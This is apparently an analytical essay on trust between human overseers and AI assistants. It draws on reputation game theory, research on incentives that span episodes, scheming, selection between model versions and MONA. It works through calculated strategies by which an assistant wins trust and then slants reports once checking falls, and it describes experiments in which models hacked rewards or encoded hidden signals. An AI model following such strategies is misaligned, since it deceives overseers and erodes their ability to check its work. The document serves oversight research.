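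Suppose instead that the overseer forgives the assistant after five reports. The penalty is then at most q × 5 × (v − w), however patient the assistant is. If she discovers one deception in ten, any deception that gains the assistant more than 1.5 points leaves it better off. Zahedi and Sreedharan's planners could keep exploiting their supervisor because she took away only one level of trust each time, and they could soon win it back.

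### When the future stops being worth protecting

If the assistant knows that a report is its last, it faces no penalty for slanting it, because it has no later earnings to lose. How many earlier reports it will also slant depends on detection. Suppose an honest report earns 1 point, a slanted one earns 3, and the overseer dismisses the assistant as soon as she discovers a slant. If she discovers half of the slanted reports, an assistant that doesn't discount the future will slant only the last two. If she discovers one in ten, it will slant the last 11. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, which models agents forced to serve two rival intelligence services for a limited time, gives this unravelling from the end as one reason such arrangements must eventually collapse.

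An assistant that expects to be replaced, but doesn't know when, will act as if it were less patient. If there is a 10% chance of replacement after each report, even an assistant that values future points fully has an effective discount factor of 0.9. If one betrayal in ten is discovered, the amount needed to tempt it is again 1.9 points. This assumes that it has no stake in the points its successor earns. If it did, it would have more future points to lose.

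An assistant that would never slant a routine report may still slant one when the gain is unusually large. In the first example, with half of deceptions discovered, an assistant would pass up a hundred chances to gain 5 points by deceiving and then take one worth 20. Its accurate record on the first hundred would not help her predict the exception.

When all the payoffs grow together, though, growth encourages honesty. Suppose they rise by 5% with each report, the discount factor is 0.9, and each deception has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. Deception must then earn about 2.7 times as much as honest work to tempt the assistant, compared with 1.9 times when payoffs are constant. If it earns 2.5 times as much, the assistant will stay honest while it expects the growth to continue and deceive her once the growth stops. For the same reason, starting with small stakes protects her only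 while the assistant expects better payoffs later.

### Why reputations fade when monitoring is imperfect

The remaining test of the reassuring view is imperfect detection. In the simplest models, one observed betrayal is enough to establish an agent's character, but in practice a bad result may be an honest mistake. Fudenberg and colleagues mention the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which in 1992 promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses abroad wiped out the surplus.

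Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is sometimes wrong. They find that an opportunist can repeatedly manipulate prices with misleading announcements without ever being fully found out.

For example, suppose an honest adviser's tips are right 80% of the time, and a liar, who always gives the opposite tip, is right 20% of the time. An investor who is 90% sure that her adviser is honest should still be 69% sure after one bad tip. If honest advisers were never wrong, one bad tip would prove that the adviser was a liar. An assistant that makes occasional honest mistakes can therefore hide some slanted reports among them.

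According to *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), an opportunist can't hide this way forever. In the paper's model, observers see only a noisy signal of what a long-lived player did. Any signal can follow any action, so no single signal proves what the player did, but observers can learn how it is behaving from the frequency of each signal over many rounds. The player may be committed to a fixed action that an ordinary player would not choose if the game were played only once. If the player is in fact ordinary, the probability that observers assign to its being committed falls towards zero in every Nash equilibrium.

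The proof assumes, for contradiction, that observers remain unsure forever. The two kinds of player would then have to produce the same signals, so the ordinary player would have to behave as if it were committed. Observers would come to expect this and attribute any bad signal to chance. But then the ordinary player would lose almost nothing by cheating a little, so it would cheat, and the signals would eventually differ.

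A single slanted report does little harm to an assistant's reputation, but many together can destroy it. Suppose errors appear in 5% of honest reports and 15% of slanted ones, and the overseer is 99% sure that the assistant is honest. One error should lower her confidence only to about 97%. If the assistant slants 100 reports and 15 contain errors, her confidence should fall to about 8%.

This is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's result that a patient player earns nearly as much as a committed one. Cripps and colleagues point out that Levine and Fudenberg measure earnings from the start of the relationship. For a more patient player, the profitable early phase can last longer and makes up more of its total earnings. But for any fixed degree of patience, the phase eventually ends. The theorem doesn't specify how soon, so an overseer can't use it to decide when to start worrying. It matters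 most to someone who joins a relationship that has been going on for an unknown length of time.

Cooperation can survive after a reputation fades, since the threat of punishment may still support some good behaviour. Cripps and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has the same payoffs as the firm's. If a good result follows high effort 90% of the time and low effort 10% of the time, a patient player without a reputation can average at most 1.875 points instead of 2. If low effort gives a good result 60% of the time, the maximum falls to about 1.67. Under a further technical assumption, there are also equilibria in which the ordinary player very probably ends up making low effort every time.

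Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation can last only if something keeps renewing doubt about the player's character, such as the possibility that it changes over time. Regular updates to an AI assistant could create that doubt. An overseer who knew that any update might change the assistant's conduct would have reason to keep paying attention, and an honest assistant would have to keep earning her trust.

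### When every agent is tempted

Most of these models include an agent that will never misbehave, whatever it stands to gain. Harry Pei's *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) drops this assumption. In its model, a seller deals with a series of buyers, each of whom decides whether to trust the seller. A buyer who trusts the seller gains b if the seller chooses high effort and loses c if the seller chooses low effort. A trusted seller earns 1 point from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort. The cost of high effort, θ, differs between sellers, but every seller would earn more from the current buyer by betraying that buyer's trust.

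Buyers can still trust such a seller, as long as they expect high effort at least c / (b + c) of the time. Pei calculates the most that a patient seller can earn in equilibrium. A higher-cost seller can earn more when buyers think it might have a lower cost than when they know its cost. Suppose b and c are equal and the possible costs are 0.2 and 0.6. A seller with the higher cost can average at most 0.4 points if buyers know its cost, but it can average about 0.62 if they don't.

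In the equilibria that are best for sellers, they regularly betray buyers. A seller builds a reputation, uses some of it up with low effort, and then rebuilds it. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, a seller's reputation during this phase depends only on how often it has made high and low effort, much like the two totals in Guo and Yang's model of trust. Sellers whose costs are neither the highest nor the lowest eventually make high effort c / (b + c) of the time. At that rate, buyers who trust them gain nothing on average, because their losses from low effort cancel out their gains from high effort.

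An assistant like this would lapse repeatedly but do good work after each lapse, giving its overseer just enough reason to keep using it. An overseer watching for a single dramatic betrayal would never see one. But Pei's results describe only what is best for the seller. The same game also has equilibria in which nobody ever trusts the seller.

### How real overseers differ from the one in the theory

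The overseer in these models updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weighs evidence by how likely it would be under each explanation. She also knows the equilibrium, so she knows what each kind of assistant would do in any situation. In the report version of Kreps and Wilson's game, both kinds are honest early on, so early honest reports don't help her tell them apart. If she starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the assistant is committed, she still thinks so when ten reports are left. She has relied on it until then only because she knows that an opportunist wouldn't betray her yet.

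In the trust experiments, people usually trusted a machine more as it succeeded. A real overseer could therefore reach the last ten reports almost certain that the assistant is trustworthy. The overseer in the theory starts to withdraw her trust near the end, even if the record is perfect. A person who expects the next report to be like the previous ones has no reason to do so, and complacency may make her checks less careful. An opportunist could probably gain more from her than from the overseer in the theory.

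People may also respond to a betrayal differently from the overseer in the report game. That overseer permanently stops trusting the assistant after one report is proven slanted, because a committed assistant would never have written it. In Guo and Yang's model, an assistant with a long good record can still be trusted after many such discoveries. Some people behave more like the game's overseer, such as those in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who stopped using a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes.

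Bayes' rule also can't raise a probability that starts at zero. An overseer who had never considered that the assistant might deceive her would treat each slanted report she caught as a mistake. She might come to doubt the assistant's ability, but no number of these reports would make her doubt its honesty.

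## How an incentive that spans episodes can reach an AI system

Economists assume that the opportunists in their models care about earnings over the whole relationship. An AI system takes later episodes into account only if something in its training or use leads it to. Otherwise, the assistant would do nothing to win the overseer's trust, even if that trust could be worth a great deal to it.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

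Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, separate three claims that people often treat as one. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it does behave that way.

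One example is a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some users are easier to predict than others, it has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. This incentive stays hidden from the recommender if training never connects today's recommendations with who is still using the service next week. Even if training reveals the incentive, the recommender may not pursue it, for instance because working out which articles drive people away is too hard.

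The path test finds incentives in a diagram. Whether a learner responds to them also depends on its learning algorithm, so a developer can reveal a hidden incentive by changing the algorithm without changing the score.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past self

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of whether an algorithm keeps such incentives hidden. In one, a learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The high guess raises the squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it later.

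In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. It cooperates or defects in each round, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next, so an agent with a discount factor above 0.5 does better by cooperating. Constant cooperation averages 0 points per round, and constant defection averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should ignore the future and defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation resembles the patient assistant's honest report at the middle level of trust.

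Simple learners, which adjust a single policy to raise the current reward, passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often failed. Every learner was myopic, but a habitual cooperator entered the round that decided its survival having already cooperated and scored 0, while a habitual defector scored −0.5, so selection tended to keep the cooperators. This happened only with large populations (the largest had 1,000 learners) and short intervals between selections.

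Q-learning, which estimates the reward that each action brings, failed in 10 of 30 runs. Its actions came in streaks, so each move usually followed one of the same kind, and its averages could make cooperating and defecting look about equally good. It failed only when the researchers gave it an artificial memory of one bad defection and started it as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

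Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article made them more interested in similar ones, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed its users more than the ordinary recommender did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below that. Rotating learners between environments had worked as a remedy in the small tests, but it did not help here.

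These experiments are six years old and were tiny even then. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable number, and the researchers built the recommender's influence on its users into the simulation. The experiments established that a myopic learner inside a larger selection process can behave as if it were patient. Later work has studied parts of the problem in much larger systems. In 2025, *MONA* showed that language models can learn to use one step to set up a later one, and OpenAI's trouble with a flattering model that year showed how selection between versions works in a real product.

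### Training episodes, sessions and relationships

An analyst applying these ideas to the report-writing assistant has to distinguish three spans of time. The training episode is Carlsmith's incentivized episode, the span within which training rewards or penalizes the model for the consequences of its actions. A session is one sitting with a user. The relationship includes all interactions between the overseer and the assistant, possibly across several versions of the underlying model.

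A training episode can be shorter or longer than a session. If developers train a chatbot by rating single replies, the episode is shorter, and training does not reward the chatbot for winning trust in its first reply and using it in its tenth. If they reward an agent for a month of work, one episode contains many sessions. Carlsmith writes in *Scheming AIs* that the length of training sets an outer limit, since training that runs from January to July cannot penalise a model for neglecting consequences more than six months away. He adds that someone who called each predicted word fragment an episode would wrongly conclude that language models never face pressure to prepare for later fragments.

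A system can draw on a long history without being under any pressure to plan ahead. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a model on real conversations with a reward that takes the user's long-term history into account. The reward model uses that history to judge what the user likes, but the preferences it learns still concern single turns.

### Reward that covers several sessions

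The most direct route is for developers to add up reward over several sessions with the same person. If the assistant is trained on its total score for two reports, training reinforces an honest first report partly because of the second report's score. The assistant can then learn to build trust and exploit it later without reasoning about trust at all.

An incentive that spans episodes can reach an AI system only if the same user appears in several sessions during training and training credits earlier replies with later scores. The user's trust must also affect those scores enough for the learner to detect. Collecting such data from real people is slow because episodes run in real time and may last a month. Developers can use simulated users instead, but the system can't learn to exploit trust if those users never become less careful.

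Most current work does not create an incentive that spans episodes. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) argues that existing reinforcement learning methods for dialogue favour immediate reward over the long-term value of a conversation. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains agents to take notes for future sessions, but it scores each set of notes immediately, by how completely they record the preferences the user has just revealed. The notes help in later sessions, but that help does not affect the reward.

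Developers more often use a quick signal that predicts long-term results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model on users' "Love" reactions to replies, partly because these reactions correlated with users still being active 14 days later. When the share of "Love" reactions on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, which is the difference between a 50% chance of staying and about 52%. For recommendations at the image-sharing site Pinterest, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses recorded user behaviour to learn which signals can stand in for long-term value, and so avoids training directly on long-term rewards.

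A system trained on such a proxy is rewarded for behavior in the current session that usually goes with people coming back, not for the later sessions themselves. If gaining trust is part of that behavior, training will reinforce it, and the system may become good at gaining trust without learning to exploit it. To learn exploitation, the system must be rewarded for that too, for instance because a misleading answer also earns a heart.

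Commercial pressure favours longer horizons. After withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI admitted, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would change how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is a sensible response to flattery, which pleases people at first and serves them badly later. But if the company trains the model on satisfaction measured over weeks, it also gives the model an incentive to influence what users think of it weeks later.

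### Choosing between versions

Developers can create a long horizon without changing the reward, by choosing which models to keep. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft. The developers then keep whichever agent does best in the final game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to prepare for the last would have an advantage, even if training within each game was entirely short-sighted.

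This route requires candidate versions that affect people differently over time, and a choice between them that depends on a measure spanning several sessions, such as the rate at which users return.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process of this kind, in which the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they use the product. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour of the April 2025 update was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the candidate labelled "HH" internally won because users returned to it more often. Daily and weekly return rates had become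 key measures of success. OpenAI's account mentions usage patterns but does not single out return rates.

The case is good evidence that companies select between models on measures that can span sessions, and that this can favour a model that pleases people at their expense. It is weak evidence of a model building trust in order to exploit it later, because the flattery earned approval at once. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, so short-term training alone could have produced the flattery. Users and staff noticed it within days.

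Selection between versions is also imprecise. Picking the best of eight candidates conveys three bits of information, whereas training adjusts a model many times, and Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than training. A company that tests a handful of versions is unlikely to find one that times a betrayal precisely. It could more easily select a general trait, such as sounding confident, that makes people check less.

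Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues more broadly in its "behavioral selection model" that we should expect AIs to have motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. If models are selected because users come back to them, a model that wants users to come back fits as well as one that wants to help them.

### Goals that outlast the episode

The third route doesn't require any reward from later episodes. A system trained on short episodes might learn a goal that happens to have no time limit. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. If the model never has a chance to give up coins now for coins later, "get coins in the next ten minutes" and "get coins, ever" may earn the same reward. In that case, training doesn't determine which goal it learns.

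A model may develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, because goals don't naturally come with deadlines. A model that wants to solve a maths problem may still want it solved after the five minutes it was given. During training, a model may also measure time in steps or words, which correspond only loosely to days. However, training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead the model to sacrifice reward in the current episode. For example, a model that spent its five minutes writing an appeal for future mathematicians to solve the problem would score badly.

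Developers can sharpen that penalty by offering a model fewer coins now for more later and training it against accepting. Carlsmith thinks this works best early, before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might decline the offer to keep its long-term goal, just as the patient assistant passed the overseer's trap at a 40% check rate.

Training might also push a model towards a long-term goal because a model with such a goal would try to score well. But training makes small changes, each of which has to improve the score, and Carlsmith doubts that slightly lengthening a model's time horizon would improve it. He compares this to making someone who wants to spend the evening with his family care about the distant future by slightly adjusting his brain. He doesn't rule out that training could create a long-term goal this way, since systems with many dimensions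 often offer paths that nobody would guess.

For the assistant to build trust by this route, it would need a goal that the overseer's later decisions affect, such as steering contracts to a particular supplier. It would have to know that the same overseer will read its later reports and that she checks less as her trust grows. The goal would also have to be strong enough to guide its behaviour through months of good work. If all this held, the assistant would wait to exploit her trust, even though its developers had scored it one report at a time.

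The theory is much more developed than the evidence. In 2023, before most of the experiments on deceptive language models, Carlsmith knew of no case in which such scheming had arisen naturally. Good behaviour in training can't rule out scheming either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it. The post also acknowledges that the selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them. Carlsmith thinks such reflection is one way a long-term goal could emerge.

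Carlsmith also expects longer training episodes to make such goals somewhat more likely, because the AI gets into the habit of thinking about distant consequences. Developers may even want an AI to have these goals. A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each training signal, so it might reward actions that look likely to raise profit. If this works as intended, the AI will care about results that come long after its training episodes end.

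### Planning with a persistent memory

An AI can also plan across sessions because its users ask it to. Suppose the overseer's company tells the assistant to get a contract renewed at the end of the year and lets it keep notes. After each session, the assistant records which claims the overseer questioned and which sources she opened. At the next session, it reads the notes, estimates how closely she will check that day, and chooses what to write accordingly. A general ability to plan, a year-long goal and a record of her habits would be enough to produce this behaviour, even if training never rewarded it.

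The notes don't have to contain a plan, because the same model runs in every session and could work out the same rule each time from the same facts about her. An inspector might find only a log of which sources she tends to open, which a considerate assistant would also keep.

Researchers are building the memory this route requires. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) uses reinforcement learning while an agent is in use to teach it, from continuing feedback, what to remember and when to bring it up. The goal is for the agent to keep meeting a user's changing expectations over linked sessions, without human intervention. This method combines a persistent memory with a learning signal from the agent's relationship with the user, although its purpose is better conversation and the paper does not address deception.

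There is little evidence that memory makes a deployed system more manipulative. OpenAI reported that user memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Flattery that draws on a user's history is also different from a plan to exploit the user's trust later.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that an AI that aims at reward, or at something close to it, may start deployment with modest, short-term aims and develop more coordinated, long-term ones through shared context or other channels between its instances. This is a prediction, but if it is right, testing the time horizon of a model's aims only at release would not be enough.

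### Who holds the trust

The overseer has so far trusted "the assistant" as if it were one lasting thing, but she might be trusting a single conversation, a model version that lasts until the next update, or a brand that survives every update. The trust earned by an honest report may therefore benefit something other than the system that wrote it.

At the middle level of trust, the assistant gives up 0.2 points by reporting honestly, but its next report is then worth 1.6 points more. Now suppose that 100 instances of the assistant share one reputation, and that each report changes it only a hundredth as much. An instance that counts only its own points would give up 0.2 to gain 0.016, so it slants its report. If it counts the points of all 100 instances, the total gain is 1.6 again, so it does better by reporting honestly.

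Sharing trust across instances thus weakens each instance's motive to build it, unless the instances care about one another's results, but doesn't weaken the motive to exploit it. Once other instances have raised the brand's standing, a single instance gains by slanting its answers even if it did nothing to earn that trust. The build-then-exploit pattern can therefore occur without any instance planning ahead, if honest instances build the trust and an opportunistic one exploits it.

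A successor can inherit trust in the same way. Suppose the overseer checks only one report in 20, as she did after 36 accurate ones, and keeps that rate when an update replaces the model. A new version that slants its reports from the first day will submit an average of 19 before she inspects one. The old version may have been honest, and an analysis of its incentives would have found nothing wrong.

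Companies replace models under a familiar name. OpenAI says that it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and that it did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. People can also become attached to a particular version. The Decoder reports that after GPT-5 appeared, users missed GPT-4o's friendly manner, and OpenAI brought back a warmer tone. This is only a hint about whether trust in accuracy attaches to the name or the version, because users can like a model's manner and still check its work.

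### The case that short episodes are enough

A sceptic can accept that trust is valuable and still deny that today's systems have any reason to cultivate it. Most chatbot training scores a single reply or conversation and then starts afresh. Common policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it did well within its episode, but they don't reward the earlier policy that gave the episode a favourable start. This is why the simple learners in the prisoner's dilemma defected, and why an agent trained this way doesn't learn to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit it over its lifetime. A tendency to build a user's future trust earns no reward, and it loses reward whenever building that trust means doing worse in the current episode.

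This is probably right for an assistant that developers train on single replies. But even a myopic assistant can build trust by accident, because honest reports score best for it too while trust is low. To exploit that trust later, the system only has to behave differently when people check less.

The argument also describes a form of training that developers are trying to move away from. They want agents that complete long projects and remember their users, and they already choose between models based on what users do over time. Carlsmith thinks short-sighted training is possible and may well be the default, but he still recommends closely examining and testing each algorithm, because results like the one for Q-learning are hard to foresee. A goal without a deadline could also survive short-episode training wherever it reduces reward only slightly. The sceptic's strongest point is that nothing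 described here shows a deployed model building a user's trust in order to betray it.

### Making short-sightedness deliberate

If short episodes protect overseers only by accident, developers could make the protection part of the design. The difficulty is that a short-sighted agent is poor at long tasks. *MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It keeps the agent short-sighted and lets the overseer supply the foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of:

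reward now + expected later rewards

MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest value of:

reward now + overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, which she gives without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is a good idea.

The paper tests the method on "multi-step reward hacks", in which at least two steps together earn a high score for behaviour the designer wouldn't want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were easy. Under ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward, but its code did better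 on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

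In a third experiment, an agent in a grid earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. Agents with a long horizon pushed one block in front of the camera so that they could score twice, but the fully myopic agent didn't.

The language-model experiments had only two steps, and for the programming task the researchers first had to prompt the model to write bad code so that training had something to improve. Still, in both experiments a capable model learned to use an early step to corrupt a later one. Trust-building works the same way when the later step is a report that the overseer no longer checks.

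With MONA, the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2025, the paper described the method as unnecessary for the systems of the day and recommended better monitoring first. It also describes an intermediate version in which the agent counts rewards for a fixed number of steps ahead. In the grid, longer horizons generally improved performance but also made the hack more common.

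### The approver's own trust

Approval comes from a person or a model that judges the agent, and the judge's trust can change too. The paper proves that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on its current reward and approval, but none on later states or rewards. If each report is one step, the assistant has a reason to make today's report look good to the approver but no reason to raise her trust for tomorrow.

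The overseer's trust still affects whether the assistant can mislead her today. An approver who has seen months of good work may read a proposal quickly and approve a misleading one. MONA doesn't prevent this, because the assistant needs only a single step to exploit a careless approver. But a myopic assistant won't wait for the best moment. In the earlier example, it starts slanting reports while the overseer still checks 40% of them, so on average she will inspect a slanted one within two or three reports. The patient assistant waits until she checks 20%, which raises that average to about five.

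The incentive to build trust returns if approval depends on what happens afterwards. The researchers showed this by having a fixed copy of a model finish the loan task and using the outcome as approval for the summary. The trained model learned to signal nationality through a tone that the fixed copy detected. Something similar could happen if the overseer rated Monday's report on Friday, because her rating would also reflect the week's later reports and the effect of Monday's report on her trust. The assistant would then have an incentive to influence both. Rating each report before the next one arrives would avoid this.

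An approver can also reward trust-building directly. If she gives a report high marks because it will reassure a client, the assistant learns to reassure clients. That step makes sense to her, but she may not foresee how a later report could abuse the client's trust.

Finally, MONA controls only the training inside the loop. It can't remove a long-term goal that the model acquired elsewhere, and the paper acknowledges this for a "character" that developers instil. It also doesn't control how developers choose between finished models. If they keep whichever MONA-trained version its approvers came to trust most over several months, they select for the long-term effect that they excluded from training. Selection between the learners in the prisoner's dilemma produced cooperation even though those learners were fully myopic too.

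## Building an incentive model that covers many episodes

Later episodes can matter to an AI system through its reward, through selection between versions, or through a goal with no deadline. An analyst can represent all three by choosing which later scores to add up. The rest of the model describes what changes the overseer's trust and what she does at each level of trust.

### What the analyst has to specify

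A model of many episodes needs six things.

1. The trust state and its update. The state has to hold everything about the past that affects what the overseer does next, and the update says how each new result changes it. Chen and colleagues describe trust as a compact approximation of the whole history of an interaction, which would otherwise grow too long to plan with.
2. What each side observes. The overseer may learn the truth only about reports she checks. The assistant may see her trust, or may have to guess it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), an AI either acts or asks first, and it finds out whether the human would have trusted it only if it asks.
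3. What trust changes. Besides the check rate, trust can affect permissions. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents take on work from simulated clients, a client's trust reduces the work that later tasks require and unlocks higher-tier ones.
4. How the stakes vary from one episode to the next.
5. How long the agent persists, and whether a new version inherits the trust that the old one earned.
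6. Which later scores count for the agent, and how heavily it discounts them.

Suppose the overseer in the running example has three levels of trust. She checks 80% of reports when her trust is low, 40% when it is medium and 20% when it is high. An honest report raises her trust one level, unless it is already high. A slanted report that she doesn't check has the same effect, because it looks honest to her. If she checks a slanted report, she finds the slant and her trust falls to low.

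As before, an honest report scores 1 point, a slanted one she doesn't check scores 4, and a slanted one she checks scores −3. The assistant writes five reports and counts all five scores equally. Her trust starts low, and the assistant sees its level before each report.

### The same model as a diagram and as a calculation

As an influence diagram, each episode looks like the one-report diagram, with extra arrows leading to the next episode:

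trust → check → score ← report

trust, check, report → next trust

Another arrow runs from trust to the report, because the assistant knows how much she trusts it when it writes. We unroll the diagram by drawing one copy per episode and joining the copies, which gives 20 variables for five reports. The path test then shows that the assistant may have an instrumental control incentive on her trust at every report after the first, but it doesn't measure how large these incentives are.

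To get the sizes, the analyst treats the model as a decision process whose state is the level of trust and the number of reports left. There are 15 states with two options in each, so the assistant has 32,768 possible plans. The analyst can avoid comparing them all by using backward induction, which works from the last report to the first.

On the last report, a slanted report is worth −1.6 points at low trust, 1.2 at middle trust and 2.6 at high trust, and an honest one is worth 1. With two reports left and trust at the middle level, the two options are worth:

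honest: 1 + 2.6 = 3.6

slanted: 1.2 + 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.16

Honesty leads to high trust for certain. Slanting leads there 60% of the time and to low trust otherwise. Repeating this calculation for every state gives the full table, with the best choice in brackets:

| Reports left | Low trust | Middle trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (honest) | 1.2 (slanted) | 2.6 (slanted) |
| 2 | 2.2 (honest) | 3.6 (honest) | 4.88 (slanted) |
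| 3 | 4.6 (honest) | 5.88 (honest) | 6.944 (slanted) |
| 4 | 6.88 (honest) | 7.944 (honest) | 9.075 (slanted) |
| 5 | 8.944 (honest) | 10.075 (honest) | 11.236 (slanted) |

Starting from low trust, the assistant writes two honest reports and then slants whenever trust is high. If the overseer catches it, it goes back to being honest, except that it also slants the last report if trust is at the middle level. The plan is worth 8.944 points. On average, the assistant slants 2.64 of the five reports, and there is a 51% chance that the overseer never catches it.

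Higher stakes in a later episode can delay exploitation. If every score on the fifth report were more than five times as large, an assistant with her full trust would write the fourth report honestly to avoid risking that trust just before it became most valuable.

### Measuring trust leverage

To measure how much of the 8.944 points comes from changing the overseer's trust, the analyst solves the model again with trust held at its starting level. If trust stays low, the most the assistant can earn is 5 points, from five honest reports. The difference, 3.944 points, is the assistant's trust leverage.

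After holding trust constant, the analyst should find the best plan again, because the old plan may no longer be the best one. Suppose trust starts at the middle level. If trust can change, the best plan is worth 10.075 points. If trust stays at the middle level, the best plan is to slant every report, which earns 6 points in total, so the assistant's leverage is 4.075 points. Keeping the old plan would earn only 5.2 points, because the assistant would write four honest reports to raise trust that cannot rise. The analyst would then overstate the leverage by 0.8 points.

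Leverage can also be negative. If trust always stayed high, the assistant would earn 13 points by slanting all five reports, but if trust can change, it can expect only 11.236. An overseer who starts out too trusting is better protected if her trust responds to what she finds.

Starting from low trust, the assistant's leverage is zero over one report, so an analysis of one episode misses it. Leverage rises to 0.2 points over two reports, 1.6 over three and 2.88 over four, and over long relationships it grows by about 1.1 points per report. It depends just as much on how quickly the overseer updates her trust. If she needed two good reports to raise her trust by a level, the assistant's best plan would be four honest reports followed by a slanted one, and its leverage would fall to 1.6.

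The analyst should also look for behaviour that changes with trust alone. With three reports left, the patient assistant is honest at middle trust and slants at high trust, although the task is the same. A myopic assistant also changes its behaviour with trust, but at a different point. It slants at middle trust, as in the two-report example, while the patient assistant stays honest there until the last report. With two reports left, an assistant only needs to value the next report at more than about 31% of the current one to be honest at middle trust.

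High leverage isn't evidence of planning. A myopic assistant in this model would earn about 8.03 points on average, because its honest reports at low trust raise her trust anyway. Planning ahead accounts for only about 0.9 of the 3.944 points of leverage. An analyst who finds high leverage should worry about any assistant that responds to the check rate, whether or not it plans ahead.

### Trust that nobody can see

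The example lets the assistant see the overseer's trust, which no real assistant can do. If the assistant never learns what her trust is or whether she has checked a report, and has to fix its whole schedule in advance, its best schedule is honest, honest, slanted, honest, slanted, which earns 7.92 points. Seeing her trust is worth about 1 point to the assistant, but it can still gain almost 3 points by exploiting her trust without seeing it.

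Hidden trust can also make the model harder to solve. Backward induction works in a single pass here because the best rule for each report depends on the rules for later reports but not on those for earlier ones. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses the term sufficient recall for an agent whose rules don't depend on each other in a circle. An assistant that can't see trust and doesn't remember its earlier reports may lack this property. How it should write the fourth report then depends on how it usually writes the second, and vice versa, so the analyst has to compare whole plans.

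*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring, which an observer can measure without access to anyone's thoughts. The measure works equally well for people and AI systems. It is close to ideal for predicting the assistant's incentives, because the assistant's score depends on how its work is checked rather than on how the people checking it feel.

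But an overseer may also check less because she is busy, or because checking has become more expensive. This is an identification problem, meaning that the same data fit several explanations, and more data of the same kind won't settle which is right. The explanations predict different reactions to catching a slanted report, which will make her check more if she had been checking less out of trust, but may change very little if she has forty other reports to read.

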